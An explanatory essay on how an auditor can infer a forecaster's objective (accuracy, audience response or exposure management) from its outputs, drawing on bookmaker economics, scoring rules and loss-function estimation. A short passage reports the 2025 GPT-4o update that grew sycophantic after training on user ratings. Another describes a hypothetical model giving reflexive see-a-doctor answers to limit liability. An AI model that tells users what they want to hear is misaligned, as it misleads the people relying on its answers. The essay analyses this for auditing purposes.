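# Inferring a Predictor's Objective from Its Outputs: Bookmakers, Forecasters and AI Systems

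## Published predictions, betting odds and three possible objectives

Weather services, bookmakers, economists and AI systems all publish predictions. These are often honest attempts to get the answer right, and readers usually take them that way. But a publisher can also gain from how people react to a prediction, or from avoiding a loss when the prediction fails, and a system built for those gains may publish something other than its best estimate. Here, a system's objective means whatever its makers chose or trained its outputs to achieve. A system can have an objective in this sense without wanting anything, and its owner may describe that objective incorrectly. Inferring the objective means working it out from the system's outputs and whatever other data an outside auditor can get.

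Economists have written about one version of this problem, the bookmaker's, for more than half a century. In February 2026 the Seattle Seahawks met the New England Patriots in the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. According to theScore's *Super Bowl betting insights*, Seattle opened as favourites by 3.5 points, and the margin soon moved to 4.5. A bet on Seattle at 4.5 paid out only if Seattle won by at least five points. At one bookmaker, theScore Bet, 72.9% of the money customers had bet on this question was on Seattle.

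Bookmakers may have set the line at 4.5 because they thought Seattle was about as likely as not to win by that much. They may instead have seen that the public wanted to back Seattle and would keep doing so at a slightly worse price. Or money may have been piling up on Seattle, and they raised the number to make New England more attractive and reduce their potential losses. Under all three explanations, the line would move slightly in the same direction. Seattle won 29–13, but a single result doesn't help distinguish between them. Economists call two objectives observationally equivalent when they would produce the same data, and much of the difficulty in inferring a predictor's objective is finding data that would differ between objectives.

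### Accuracy, audience response and exposure

A system with an accuracy objective publishes the prediction that best matches what will happen. For a bookmaker, this means estimating the chance that a bet wins and adding a commission. *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026), a lecture course at University College Dublin, gives the rule as D = (1 − m)/p, where D is the amount returned on a winning one-euro bet, p is the estimated probability and m is the bookmaker's margin. A language model has the same objective if its training rewards it for stating probabilities close to the actual outcomes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on events from the prediction market Polymarket.

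Under an audience-response objective, the predictor aims to get a response from the people who see the prediction, such as betting, clicking, agreeing, coming back or paying. The economist Steven Levitt (2002) points out in *How Do Markets Function?* that a bookmaker who knows that local bettors like the local team can offer worse odds on that team and still take their money. For AI, the best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it sacrificed accuracy to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably contributed, along with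 other changes in the update.

Exposure management means choosing outputs to limit the publisher's own possible loss, liability or blame. Whelan (2026) gives a tennis example in *The Book Balancing Myth*. A bookmaker takes €800 on Aryna Sabalenka and €200 on Emma Raducanu, and sets the odds so that it pays out €950 whoever wins. It keeps €50 for certain, without needing to estimate who will win. A developer would be doing something similar if it trained a language model to answer every medical question with advice to see a doctor, however clear the evidence, because a wrong answer could bring a lawsuit. That advice might also protect the patient, so it does not by itself show whose risk the developer meant to reduce.

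The last two objectives are easy to confuse because both require a bookmaker to know its customers, but the bookmaker uses that knowledge differently in each case. A bookmaker that wants no exposure moves the price until the money is balanced between the two sides, while one that exploits its customers' tastes may be willing to leave most of the money on the popular side, at a price that favours the house.

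Real systems mix these aims. Oxera's *At odds with reality?* (2006), a consultancy's account of the betting industry, suggests that bookmakers base their opening odds on a judgement about probability, because no bets have come in yet, and then adjust them as money comes in. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the factors in its rewards, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. It also says that the April changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. So an auditor will often be estimating how much weight each aim gets, and those weights can change between model releases or in the days before a match.

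### The arithmetic of a bet

The 4.5 in the Super Bowl example is a point spread, a handicap that makes a bet on the game nearly even. Seattle "covers" the spread if it wins by more than 4.5 points. American bookmakers typically ask a bettor on either side to risk $110 to win $100. In decimal odds, which give the total returned per dollar staked, that is 210/110, or 1.91. The share of bets a bettor must win to break even is one divided by the decimal odds, which here is 110/210, or 52.4%. A bettor who wins half of these bets therefore loses money slowly.

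Suppose ten people stake $110 each on Seattle and ten stake $110 each on New England. The handle, the total amount staked, is $2,200. Whichever side wins, the bookmaker pays ten winners $210 each and keeps $100. This is a balanced book, and the share of the handle the bookmaker keeps, here 4.5%, is the hold. *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits* (Humphreys, 2010) shows that at this price the bookmaker profits whatever the result as long as each side has between 47.6% and 52.4% of the money. theScore Bet had 72.9% on Seattle, far outside that range. At the usual price, it stood to lose about $39 on every $100 of spread bets if Seattle covered and to gain about $48 if Seattle did not.

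Regulators use "hold" differently, to mean the share of stakes a bookmaker actually keeps. The Nevada Gaming Control Board (2026) reported that the state's 186 sports books kept 7.4% of the $133.8 million staked on this Super Bowl. Over the last ten Super Bowls, the figure ranged from 0.7% to 14.6%. These totals also combine every kind of bet, so an auditor couldn't use them alone to tell how the spread bets had gone. ESPN's *Taking the under* reported that most Nevada bettors had backed Seattle and Seattle covered, but the books did well on side bets, such as those on a popular Seattle receiver who didn't score a touchdown.

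Converting betting odds into a probability requires removing the bookmaker's commission. For bets on which team would win outright, TheScore listed Seattle at −230, meaning a $230 stake wins $100, and New England at +200, meaning a $100 stake wins $200. The decimal odds are 1.435 and 3.00.

- One divided by each gives 0.697 and 0.333.
- These add up to 1.030. Real probabilities would add up to 1, and the excess comes from the commission.
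- Dividing each figure by 1.030 gives implied probabilities of 67.6% for Seattle and 32.4% for New England.

A bettor risks $110 to win $100 on either side of the spread, so the same steps give each side a 50% probability. A spread of 4.5, read as a forecast, implies a 50% chance that Seattle wins by five or more.

This method divides the commission between the two sides in proportion to their prices, which is right only if bettors on both sides lose at the same average rate. Whelan warns that they often do not. Where bookmakers price outsiders worse than favourites, the method overstates the outsider's chance. But an auditor who suspects shading, meaning a gap between the probability a price implies and the true one, is looking for this kind of uneven pricing. The auditor cannot measure that gap from the price alone and needs an independent estimate of the true probability, usually from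 the results of many games.

The bookmaker theScore Bet was better off if Seattle won outright, even though 62.3% of the money bet on the outright winner was on Seattle. Winning bets on Seattle paid much less than winning bets on New England, so a balanced book needed 67.6% of the money on Seattle. The lean is the gap between the actual share and the balancing share, and here it was about five points towards New England. If everyone had bet at the listed prices, the bookmaker would have lost about 13% of the money bet on the outright winner had New England won. On the spread, however, it needed Seattle to fall short.

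### Calibration and proper scoring rules

One test of a forecaster's accuracy is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) stresses that this holds only in aggregate: about three in ten of these events should not happen, so one failure is not evidence of a bad forecast.

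Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve with little knowledge. If home teams win 55% of the games in a league, a forecaster who gives every home team a 55% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish one game from another. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls this missing quality sharpness, the statisticians' term, and describes the goal as the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

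A proper scoring rule rewards both at once. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

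Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Here is the penalty it should expect for each of three possible reports, under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the report and the outcome, and under a score that uses the absolute gap.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected unsquared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.42 |
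| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 minimises their expected Brier score by reporting 0.7. That expected score is 0.21, and reporting any other probability p adds (p − 0.7)². If the penalty is instead the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Scoring only whether the favoured outcome happened doesn't encourage honest probabilities either, since forecasts of 51% and 99% then earn the same reward.

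Ye and colleagues used the Brier score as the training reward for GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model that searched news archives before each forecast. Its average score on held-out events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These questions often had several possible answers, which puts the scores on a different scale; spreading probability evenly over the answers scored 0.771. They split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, the difference between what its evidence supports and what it states. Only the reporting gap helps reveal the forecaster's objective, but an outsider can observe only the sum of the two gaps.

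They also found that a proper score does not guarantee an accuracy objective, so a developer who sincerely claims to train for accuracy could be slightly wrong. A common training method compares several of the model's answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. When a question has several possible outcomes, that division can shift the probabilities the model learns to report. In the experiments, it made the probabilistic forecasts worse but hardly changed how often the top pick was right.

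### The textbook bookmaker

For decades economists assumed that bookmakers had little interest in accuracy. Pankoff's *Market Efficiency and Football Betting* (1968), one of the first academic papers on betting, described the bookmaker's role as "primarily that of broker", someone who lives on commission and passes lopsided bets on to other bookmakers where possible. Linda and Bill Woodland wrote in the *Journal of Finance* in 1994 that the bookmaker "has no desire to participate as an active gambler" and sets a price to balance the wagers. The idea spread well beyond economics. Levitt quotes a website that tells novice gamblers a point spread "is NOT a prediction".

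If this view is right, odds reflect bettors' opinions, weighted by money. *The Balanced Book Myth*, a post on Whelan's website, describes a bookmaker who thinks odds of 3 on the Dallas Cowboys are profitable because Dallas will probably lose. A bookmaker who only wanted balance would ignore that belief and keep cutting the odds while too much money came in on Dallas.

Humphreys found that nearly every paper on point spreads from the previous thirty years assumed a balanced book, though to his knowledge nobody had formally modeled it. He thinks researchers made the assumption because spreads and scores were public but the amounts bet on each side were not. They then tested how well spreads predicted scores. Levitt disputed the assumption in 2002, and Whelan now teaches his students that it is completely wrong.

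### What an auditor might hold

Which of these claims anyone can test depends on the data to hand.

| Kind of data | For a bookmaker | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Odds and spreads, with the times they changed | Answers, stated probabilities, refusals |
| Outcomes | Results of games | Whether the answers proved correct |
| Audience reactions | Money and number of bets on each side | Ratings, return visits, subscriptions |
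| Internal records | Ledgers, customer limits, instructions to staff | Reward signals and their weights, internal tests |
| Power to experiment | Test bets, randomised prices | Altered prompts, retraining with a different reward |

Outsiders can usually collect a bookmaker's outputs and the outcomes for free. Bettors' reactions are harder to get. Humphreys bought his data on betting volumes from a company that had agreements with four online bookmakers. Internal records tend to become public by accident or under compulsion. Koleman Strumpf's study *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* relies on the records of illegal operations, which prosecutors in Brooklyn had obtained and later made available.

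Anyone with access to a language model can ask it the same question a thousand times and change one word, whereas a particular Super Bowl can't be replayed under different conditions. But companies usually keep the rewards used in training private, and outsiders learned about the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o because OpenAI chose to publish it. Even inside the company, the data were easy to misread. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it, but they would also have liked a model that had simply improved.

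## What each objective does to a bookmaker's prices

A bookmaker that takes point-spread bets mainly has to choose the spread. Raising it makes the favourite less likely to cover and moves some bettors to the underdog. Levitt's small model of this choice gives the bookmaker's expected profit when it prices accurately, shades or balances its book. Other economists have started from different assumptions and reached different predictions, some opposite to Levitt's.

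### Levitt's profit formula

Let p be the probability that the favourite covers, f the share of the money bet on the favourite, and v the commission, the extra amount a bettor risks for each unit they could win. When bettors risk $110 to win $100, v is 0.1. Levitt treats every bet as an attempt to win one unit, so a losing bettor pays 1 + v and a winning bettor receives 1.

Bets on the favourite lose with probability 1 − p, and bets on the underdog lose with probability p. The expected share of bets that lose is therefore

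L = f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p = f + p − 2pf

The bookmaker collects 1 + v on each losing bet and pays out 1 on each of the others, so its expected profit per bet is L(1 + v) − (1 − L). This simplifies to

profit = (2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

If p is 0.5, half of the money loses on average, however bettors divide it, and if f is 0.5, half loses whichever team covers. Either way the profit is v/2, or 5% when v is 0.1. So a bookmaker can earn its commission by predicting football games well enough to make p 0.5, or by predicting its customers' bets well enough to split the money evenly.

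The bookmaker is indifferent to the result only when the money is evenly split, although Levitt writes that it is indifferent in both cases. If the spread is accurate and 60% of the money is on the favourite, the bookmaker makes 26% if the favourite fails to cover and loses 16% if it covers. The 5% is an average over many games.

The same formula can be rearranged so that the commission stands on its own:

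profit = v/2 + 2(2 + v)(0.5 − p)(f − 0.5)

The second part is positive only if the favourite covers less than half the time and attracts more than half the money, or if both are reversed. To earn more than its commission, a bookmaker therefore has to set a slightly unfair price on the more popular team.

### Accurate pricing, shading and balancing in one example

The bookmaker can't choose p and f separately, because bettors react to the spread. Differentiating the profit formula with respect to p, and writing f′ for the rate at which the favourite's share rises with p, gives the condition for maximum profit:

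(1 − 2f) + (1 − 2p)f′ = 0

The first bracketed term is what the bookmaker would gain by worsening the favourite's chances if nobody reacted. The rest is the cost of bettors switching to the underdog, which is now the better bet. At p = 0.5 that cost is zero because the two bets are equally good. So if more than half the money is on the favourite at an accurate spread, a little shading always raises expected profit.

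Suppose v = 0.1 and f = 0.60 + 2.5(p − 0.5). At an accurate spread, 60% of the money is on the favourite, and each percentage point the bookmaker takes off the favourite's chance of covering moves 2.5% of the money to the underdog. The condition above then gives p = 0.48. A bookmaker that only wanted a balanced book would keep raising the spread until f reached 0.50, at p = 0.46.

| Strategy | Favourite's chance of covering | Share of money on favourite | Expected profit | Profit if favourite covers | Profit if it does not |
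|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pricing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5.0% | −16.0% | 26.0% |
| Shading | 0.48 | 0.55 | 5.42% | −5.5% | 15.5% |
| Balancing | 0.46 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Balancing distorts the price twice as far as shading, although people usually describe the balancing bookmaker as a neutral broker and the shading one as exploiting its customers. When customers prefer one team, the balancing bookmaker has to make that team a bad enough bet to deter a sixth of its backers. The shading bookmaker maximises profit by stopping halfway, while it still has more money on the overpriced team.

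The two strategies also differ in which bettors lose money. Under balancing, the bookmaker expects to make 13.4% on each bet on the favourite and lose 3.4% on each bet on the underdog. The underdog covers 54% of the time, above the 52.4% break-even rate, so anyone who always backed it would make money. Under shading, the underdog covers 52% of the time, and the same bettor would lose slightly. Levitt thought it would be surprising if bookmakers distorted prices enough for a simple rule like this to win more than 52.4% of the time, because winning bettors would build up their bankrolls and new ones would arrive.

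The bookmaker can reach that limit before its ideal price. If 65% of the money were on the favourite at an accurate spread, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give p = 0.47, and the underdog would cover 53% of the time. Stopping at 52.4% would reduce the expected profit only from 5.95% to 5.90%, so the bookmaker has little reason to risk going further. The same fear gives a bookmaker reason not to balance its book fully when bettors strongly prefer one side.

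In this example, accurate pricing earns less than shading and carries about twice the risk, measured by the standard deviation of profit on a game (21% against 10.5%). Neither level of risk would matter much to a large bookmaker, because profits average out over many games. Over 256 independent games of equal size, the standard deviation of the average profit under accurate pricing falls to 1.3 percentage points, well below the 5% the bookmaker expects to make. Levitt relies on this averaging when he describes the bookmaker's total risk as minimal.

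The three strategies differ much less when bettors switch sides more readily. If each percentage point off the favourite's chance moved 10% of the money instead of 2.5%, balancing would require p = 0.49 and shading p = 0.495. Shading would then add only about a tenth of a percentage point to profit, and an auditor would struggle to tell the three strategies apart. If bettors have no preference at an accurate spread, the strategies are identical, because p and f are both 0.5 under all three. An auditor therefore needs games in which the public prefers one team.

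How far the price moves also depends on how bettors are assumed to behave. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) models a bookmaker that sets a separate price for each side and bettors who bet more when they think they have a bigger advantage. A bookmaker that knows the true probability should then centre its prices a third of the way from that probability to the bettors' average belief. If a team has a 50% chance and bettors' beliefs are spread evenly between 30% and 90%, the prices centre on 53.3%. A bookmaker that knows only the bettors' beliefs can centre on 60% and still make money because bettors disagree, but one that also knows the true probability makes a third more. In both models, shading moves the price in the same direction as balancing, but not as far.

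### Three sources of margin

Levitt's formula uses a single figure for the favourite's share of the money, but that share varies across games and may vary with the result. For example, bettors might bet most heavily on favourites in the games where those bets lose. *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) allows for this by starting from Q, the expected share of the money bet on the losing side. A bookmaker keeps every dollar bet on that side and pays φ on every other dollar, where φ is the profit on a winning $1 bet (0.909 at the usual price). Its expected margin is therefore Q − φ(1 − Q), or (1 + φ)Q − φ.

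With the same price on both sides, and no ties against the spread, this splits into three parts:

margin = hold + 2(1 + φ)[θλ + p(1 − p)δ]

θ is the shading, λ is the lean, and δ is the favourite's average share of the money in games where it fails to cover minus its average share in games where it covers. If δ is positive, the public tends to back losers. If it is negative, the public's money contains information about which side will cover.

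In the worked example, the price implies a 50% chance for a favourite whose true chance is 48%, so the shading, θ, is 0.02. The favourite has 55% of the money, so the lean, λ, is 0.05. With δ at zero, the margin is 4.93%, of which 4.55% comes from the hold and 0.38% from the term that multiplies shading by lean. Levitt's formula gave 5.42% for the same bookmaker. Both figures describe the same profit, but Levitt divides it by the amount bettors stand to win and Dmochowski divides it by the amount they stake, which is 1.1 times as large. Levitt's 5% benchmark is therefore 4.5% of the amount staked, which is the figure to compare with a bookmaker's reported margin.

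Because shading and lean are multiplied, neither raises the bookmaker's profit without the other. A bookmaker with accurate prices gains nothing on average when the public bets mostly on favourites, and a bookmaker that shades against a team gains nothing if its book is balanced. In the 2026 baseball games that Dmochowski analysed, for instance, money leaned heavily towards favourites, but the bookmaker's margin was statistically indistinguishable from its hold.

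The covariance of bets with results is less familiar, but even a small amount can change the bookmaker's profit substantially. If the spread is accurate and 60% of the money overall is on favourites, the bookmaker would gain as much as it does from the best possible shading in the example if favourites that failed to cover had attracted 60.2% of the money and those that covered 59.8%. If favourites that covered had instead attracted 4.8 percentage points more than those that failed to cover, the bookmaker would lose its entire hold.

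A margin above the hold is therefore weak evidence of shading, since the public may have been wrong about individual games. A margin equal to the hold doesn't rule out shading either, because informed bettors may be winning back what the bookmaker gains from everyone else. Persistent covariance between the split of the money and the results is informative in its own right, because a bookmaker that cared only about accuracy could use the split to improve its forecasts, and the covariance should then shrink.

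### Fans who shop for better odds

Levitt assumes that the total number of bets stays fixed and that bettors only choose between sides. In practice, fans may bet nothing or go to another bookmaker if the odds on their team are poor. The economists Egon Franck, Erwin Verbeek and Stephan Nüesch argued in 2011 that a bookmaker may therefore shade prices in the opposite direction, offering better odds on a popular team to attract its price-sensitive fans.

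In a made-up example, two teams are equally likely to win, and the bookmaker sets the odds on each separately. Let m be the share of each stake that bettors lose on average. Bets on the popular team total 150 − 2,000m thousand dollars, and bets on the other team total 50 − 500m thousand. The bookmaker's profit on each team is m multiplied by the amount bet. Profit on the popular team is highest at m = 3.75%, when it attracts $75,000 in bets. Profit on the other team is highest at m = 5%, when it attracts $25,000. The popular team therefore has three-quarters of the money but offers bettors the better odds. Once the commission is removed in the usual way, its price implies a 49.7% chance of winning, when the true chance is 50%.

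If the popular team's fans were the less price-sensitive group, the same arithmetic would give them the worse odds. So a bookmaker can be responding to its customers in both cases while an auditor sees opposite biases. Without some measure of how bettors react to price, finding that popular teams are good value would not show that the bookmaker is ignoring its customers' tastes. In the example where the popular team gets the better odds, those odds also make the book more lopsided than accurate odds would, because they attract more money to the side that already has most of it.

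Competition can remove the bias altogether. Whelan (2022), in *Risk Aversion and Favorite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, considers bookmakers that are indifferent to risk and customers who take the best odds available. If one bookmaker offers poor odds on a popular team, another can offer better odds and still make a normal profit. This continues until the odds reflect the true probabilities, even though every bookmaker is trying to maximise profit rather than accuracy. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, suggest that transparent prices may have had this effect in football betting on the number of goals, where betting was lopsided but the odds were not biased.

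Accurate prices show an auditor only that the bookmaker has access to good forecasts and that something keeps its prices close to those forecasts. That could be its own policy or its competitors.

### Bettors who know more than the bookmaker

In papers published between 1991 and 1993, the economist Hyun Song Shin modelled a bookmaker facing a few insiders who already know the winner. The bookmaker's prices are biased even though it has no particular dislike of risk and ordinary bettors have no favourite team, because insiders cost it the most when a longshot wins. A winning $1 bet costs the bookmaker $4 at odds of 5 and 25 cents at odds of 1.25. Since the bookmaker cannot identify the insiders, it protects itself by offering everyone worse odds, especially on longshots.

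In Shin's model, a fraction z of the money comes from insiders and the rest goes on each contestant in proportion to its true chance. The bookmaker's price for a $1 payout on a contestant with probability p is then proportional to

√(zp + (1 − z)p²)

If competition drives the bookmaker's profit to zero and there are no insiders, the price of a $1 payout equals the outcome's probability, p. Suppose insiders bring 2% of the money to a match in which the favourite has an 80% chance. The price rises to 81.0 cents for the favourite and 21.0 cents for the outsider. People without inside knowledge then lose an average of 1.2% of their stakes if they back the favourite and 4.7% if they back the outsider. Economists call this larger loss on outsiders the favourite-longshot bias.

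The formula treats two evenly matched contestants identically, so insiders would widen the commission on a typical point-spread bet without making the price favour either side. They would also affect δ in Dmochowski's decomposition. In Shin's model, each contestant's share of the money is higher by z when it wins than when it loses, so δ is −0.02 in this example. An auditor who has only odds and results will see that bets on longshots lose too much, and could mistake this for a public fondness for long odds. With data on bets, the auditor could check whether contestants tended to attract a larger share of the money when they won.

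### Bookmakers that dislike risk

Whelan's model produces the same bias without insiders. Bettors in the model disagree about a contestant's chances but are right on average. Suppose the favourite again has an 80% chance and the bookmaker needs 5% of stakes to cover its costs and normal profit. At accurate odds, people back the favourite only if they think its chance is above 84.2%, and back the outsider only if they think the favourite's chance is below 78.9%. The commission therefore discourages more of the favourite's supporters than the outsider's. If beliefs are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, 29% of potential bettors back the favourite and 45% back the outsider.

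An accurate bookmaker can end up with a very lopsided book even when its customers have no bias. The favourite has 40% of the money, but a balanced book would need 80%. If the outsider wins, the bookmaker must pay long odds to more than half of its customers.

A bookmaker that cannot tolerate this risk can balance its book by setting odds inversely proportional to the share of money on each side. This reproduces pool betting, where winners divide the pot. Whelan solves for these odds. If bettors' estimates of the favourite's chance range from 75% to 85%, the favourite's odds rise from the accurate 1.19 to 1.23 and the outsider's fall from 4.75 to 4.18. The outsider's odds then imply a 22.7% chance of winning, although the true chance is 20%. People who bet on the outsider lose 16.4% of their stakes on average, while those who bet on the favourite lose 1.6%.

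Shin's model gives the same implied probabilities if insiders supply about 10.5% of the money. It also predicts a larger commission, with the two prices adding up to 1.10 instead of 1.05. But real bookmakers also have costs to recover, so an outsider who doesn't know those costs can't use the size of the commission to choose between the two explanations.

Whelan calculates that a bookmaker with a typical aversion to risk would set odds between the riskless and the accurate ones, with a weight of about 84% on the riskless odds. That result depends on treating each game as a separate gamble. A firm that takes bets on thousands of games can let its wins and losses average out, as Levitt noted, so it should worry much less about any one game. Whelan replies, in effect, that real bookmakers do worry, since they cut the odds on popular bets, limit stakes and close the accounts of successful customers.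 But limiting stakes and closing accounts would also protect a bookmaker from Shin's insiders, so these practices don't establish that the bookmaker dislikes variance itself.

The timing of price changes offers a better test. In *Optimal Bookmaking*, Lorig, Zhou and Zou (2019) study a bookmaker that can change its prices continuously as bets arrive. If it cares only about expected profit, its best price depends on the current probability of the outcome and on how bettors respond to prices. The bets it has already taken don't matter, because later prices can't change their expected cost, which is the number of bets multiplied by the probability that they win. A risk-averse bookmaker raises the price of an outcome as bets on it accumulate and lowers the prices of the others, even if the probabilities haven't changed. In one simulation, it also charges a much higher commission as the event approaches,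 because it has less time to even out its book.

The size of these effects is less reliable than their direction. Under one of the demand functions Lorig and colleagues use, the most profitable price for a $1 payout is the square root of the outcome's probability, so a bet on either side of a fair coin toss would cost 71 cents. Their model leaves out competition, which would prevent a bookmaker from charging that much.

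A harder problem is that bookmakers can learn from bets. According to the betting writers Ed Miller and Matthew Davidow, cited by Whelan, online bookmakers accept only small bets at first and correct their odds according to the early betting. A bookmaker aiming for accuracy would therefore also move its price after a run of bets, at least if it thought the bettors knew something. Its response to a large bet from a customer with a long losing record would be more revealing. Such a bet carries little information about the game but adds as much exposure as the same bet from anyone else, so only a bookmaker managing its exposure has a reason to move its price.

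An auditor without customer records could compare bookmakers with one another. *Optimal Pricing in the Online Betting Market* (Montone, 2015) models risk-averse bookmakers that each receive a somewhat random sample of the public's bets. One may have too much money on the home team and another too much on the away team, so they adjust their odds in different directions. News about an injury, or insiders betting on a known winner, should move every bookmaker's odds the same way. Montone also expects adjustments for risk to come late in the betting period, when an imbalance has little time left to correct itself. The number of possible outcomes is less useful as a test, because the commission rises with it in both Shin's model and Montone's.

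### Predictions side by side

In the table below, a side is "too expensive" if its price implies a higher probability than the true one. If two objectives have the same letter in a column, their predictions have the same direction, so that kind of data cannot distinguish them without measuring size. The table assumes that the public prefers one side or that the contestants are unevenly matched. In an even game with a neutral public, none of the objectives biases the price.

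| Objective | Price bias | Bet shares | Price movement | Variance of profit on a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | None | Often far from balance (C) | Follows news, including any that bets reveal (D) | High when bets are lopsided (F) |
| Audience response: shading against loyal fans | Popular side too expensive (A) | Popular side above its balancing share (C) | Follows news and changes in demand (D) | Lower than under accurate pricing |
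| Audience response: attracting price-sensitive fans | Popular side too cheap | Popular side further above its balancing share (C) | Follows news and changes in demand (D) | High (F) |
| Exposure management: fully balanced book | Popular side too expensive (A); outsiders too expensive if the public is neutral (B) | In line with the probabilities the prices imply | Follows the bookmaker's own bets, informed or not (E) | Zero |
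| Exposure management: some aversion to risk | Popular side too expensive (A); outsiders too expensive if the public is neutral (B) | Close to balance | Partly follows the bookmaker's own bets, informed or not (E) | Low (G) |
| Exposure management: protection against insiders | Outsiders too expensive (B) | Close to balance on average, with extra money on eventual winners | Follows informed bets, in the same direction at every bookmaker (D) | Low (G) |

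## What forecasts and outcomes can identify about an objective

Levitt's model starts from a bookmaker's objective and derives the bookmaker's prices. An auditor has to infer the objective from the outputs, often with only a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes. Economists developed a method for this to study public institutions that publish single-number forecasts, such as next year's budget deficit. They represent the forecaster's objective as a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible forecast error. They then look for the loss function under which the published forecasts were the best available.

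### Estimating the relative cost of errors

Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann introduced the method in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2005 and applied it to professional forecasters in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). In the simplest version, the loss from an error is proportional to its size, but the loss per unit can differ between forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high. It is α per unit when the forecast is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high.

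If the forecaster raises its forecast slightly, it loses 1 − α whenever the outcome is below the forecast and saves α whenever the outcome is above. At the best forecast, these balance:

(1 − α) × P(outcome below forecast) = α × P(outcome above forecast)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that the outcome falls below the forecast equals α. A forecaster with α = 0.5 publishes the median, and one with α = 0.65 publishes the 0.65 quantile, which the outcome has a 65% chance of falling below. An auditor can therefore estimate α by counting how often outcomes fall below the forecasts.

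The balance should also hold in any circumstances the forecaster could recognise. If outcomes fell below the forecast 80% of the time after recessions and 50% of the time otherwise, the forecaster could have reduced its own costs by adjusting its forecasts after recessions. For any variable v that the forecaster knew when it published,

E[v × (B − α)] = 0

where B is 1 if the outcome falls below the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. Economists call this a moment condition and the variables instruments. Typical instruments are a constant, the last forecast error and the latest published outcome.

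Each instrument gives its own estimate of α. The method combines these into one estimate and uses the J statistic to measure how far the conditions are from holding at that value. If a single α explains the forecasts, J follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of instruments. A large J means that the forecasts contain some predictable error that no single α can explain. The auditor needs only a few things the forecaster must have known, not its model or all of its information.

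The 2005 article applied the method to forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The forecasts could pass or fail a test of rationality depending on whether the test allowed errors in one direction to be worse for the forecaster than errors in the other. For some countries, the estimates implied that under-predicting a deficit was up to three times as bad as over-predicting it. That would make sense for an institution that wanted governments to be careful with money, but the estimates contain no information about motives. They are also imprecise, because there were only about twenty annual forecasts for each country.

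### An example with 200 forecasts

Suppose a trade association has forecast its members' monthly sales 200 times, and actual sales fell below the forecast 130 times. The estimate of α is 0.65, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/200) = 0.034. If the association's loss is proportional to the size of the error in each direction, it treats a forecast that is too low as 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 times as bad as one that is equally too high. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.5.

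The association may publish high forecasts because its members lose more from running out of stock than from having too much. It may also do so because it has noticed that members renew their subscriptions when the outlook is good. The first reason serves the members and the second is an audience-response objective, but either could produce the same α.

Alternatively, the association may want to publish the median but have biased information. Suppose sales in a given month are normally distributed around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The 0.65 quantile is 103.9. If the association's surveys lead it to believe that the median is 103.9, it publishes the same number as it would if it had accurate information and wanted to publish the 0.65 quantile. If this happens every month, the two explanations predict identical data, so collecting more data doesn't help distinguish them.

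Instruments can rule out some kinds of bias. Suppose half the months are calm, with a standard deviation of 5, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 20.

| Forecaster | Published forecast above true median by | Outcomes below forecast, of 100 calm months | Outcomes below forecast, of 100 volatile months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the 0.65 quantile | 1.9 in calm months, 7.7 in volatile months | 65 | 65 |
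| Aims at the median, with information always 3.2 too high | 3.2 | 74 | 56 |
| Aims at the median, with bias that grows with uncertainty | 1.9 in calm months, 7.7 in volatile months | 65 | 65 |

Each of the three forecasters has 130 outcomes below the forecast. With volatility as an instrument, the constant bias produces a J statistic of about 7.1 with one degree of freedom. A value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the test can't distinguish the quantile forecaster from the one whose bias grows with uncertainty.

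The figure of 1.86 also depends on costs being proportional to errors. If costs rise with the square of the error instead, the same forecasts of normally distributed sales imply that a forecast that is too low costs 2.6 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

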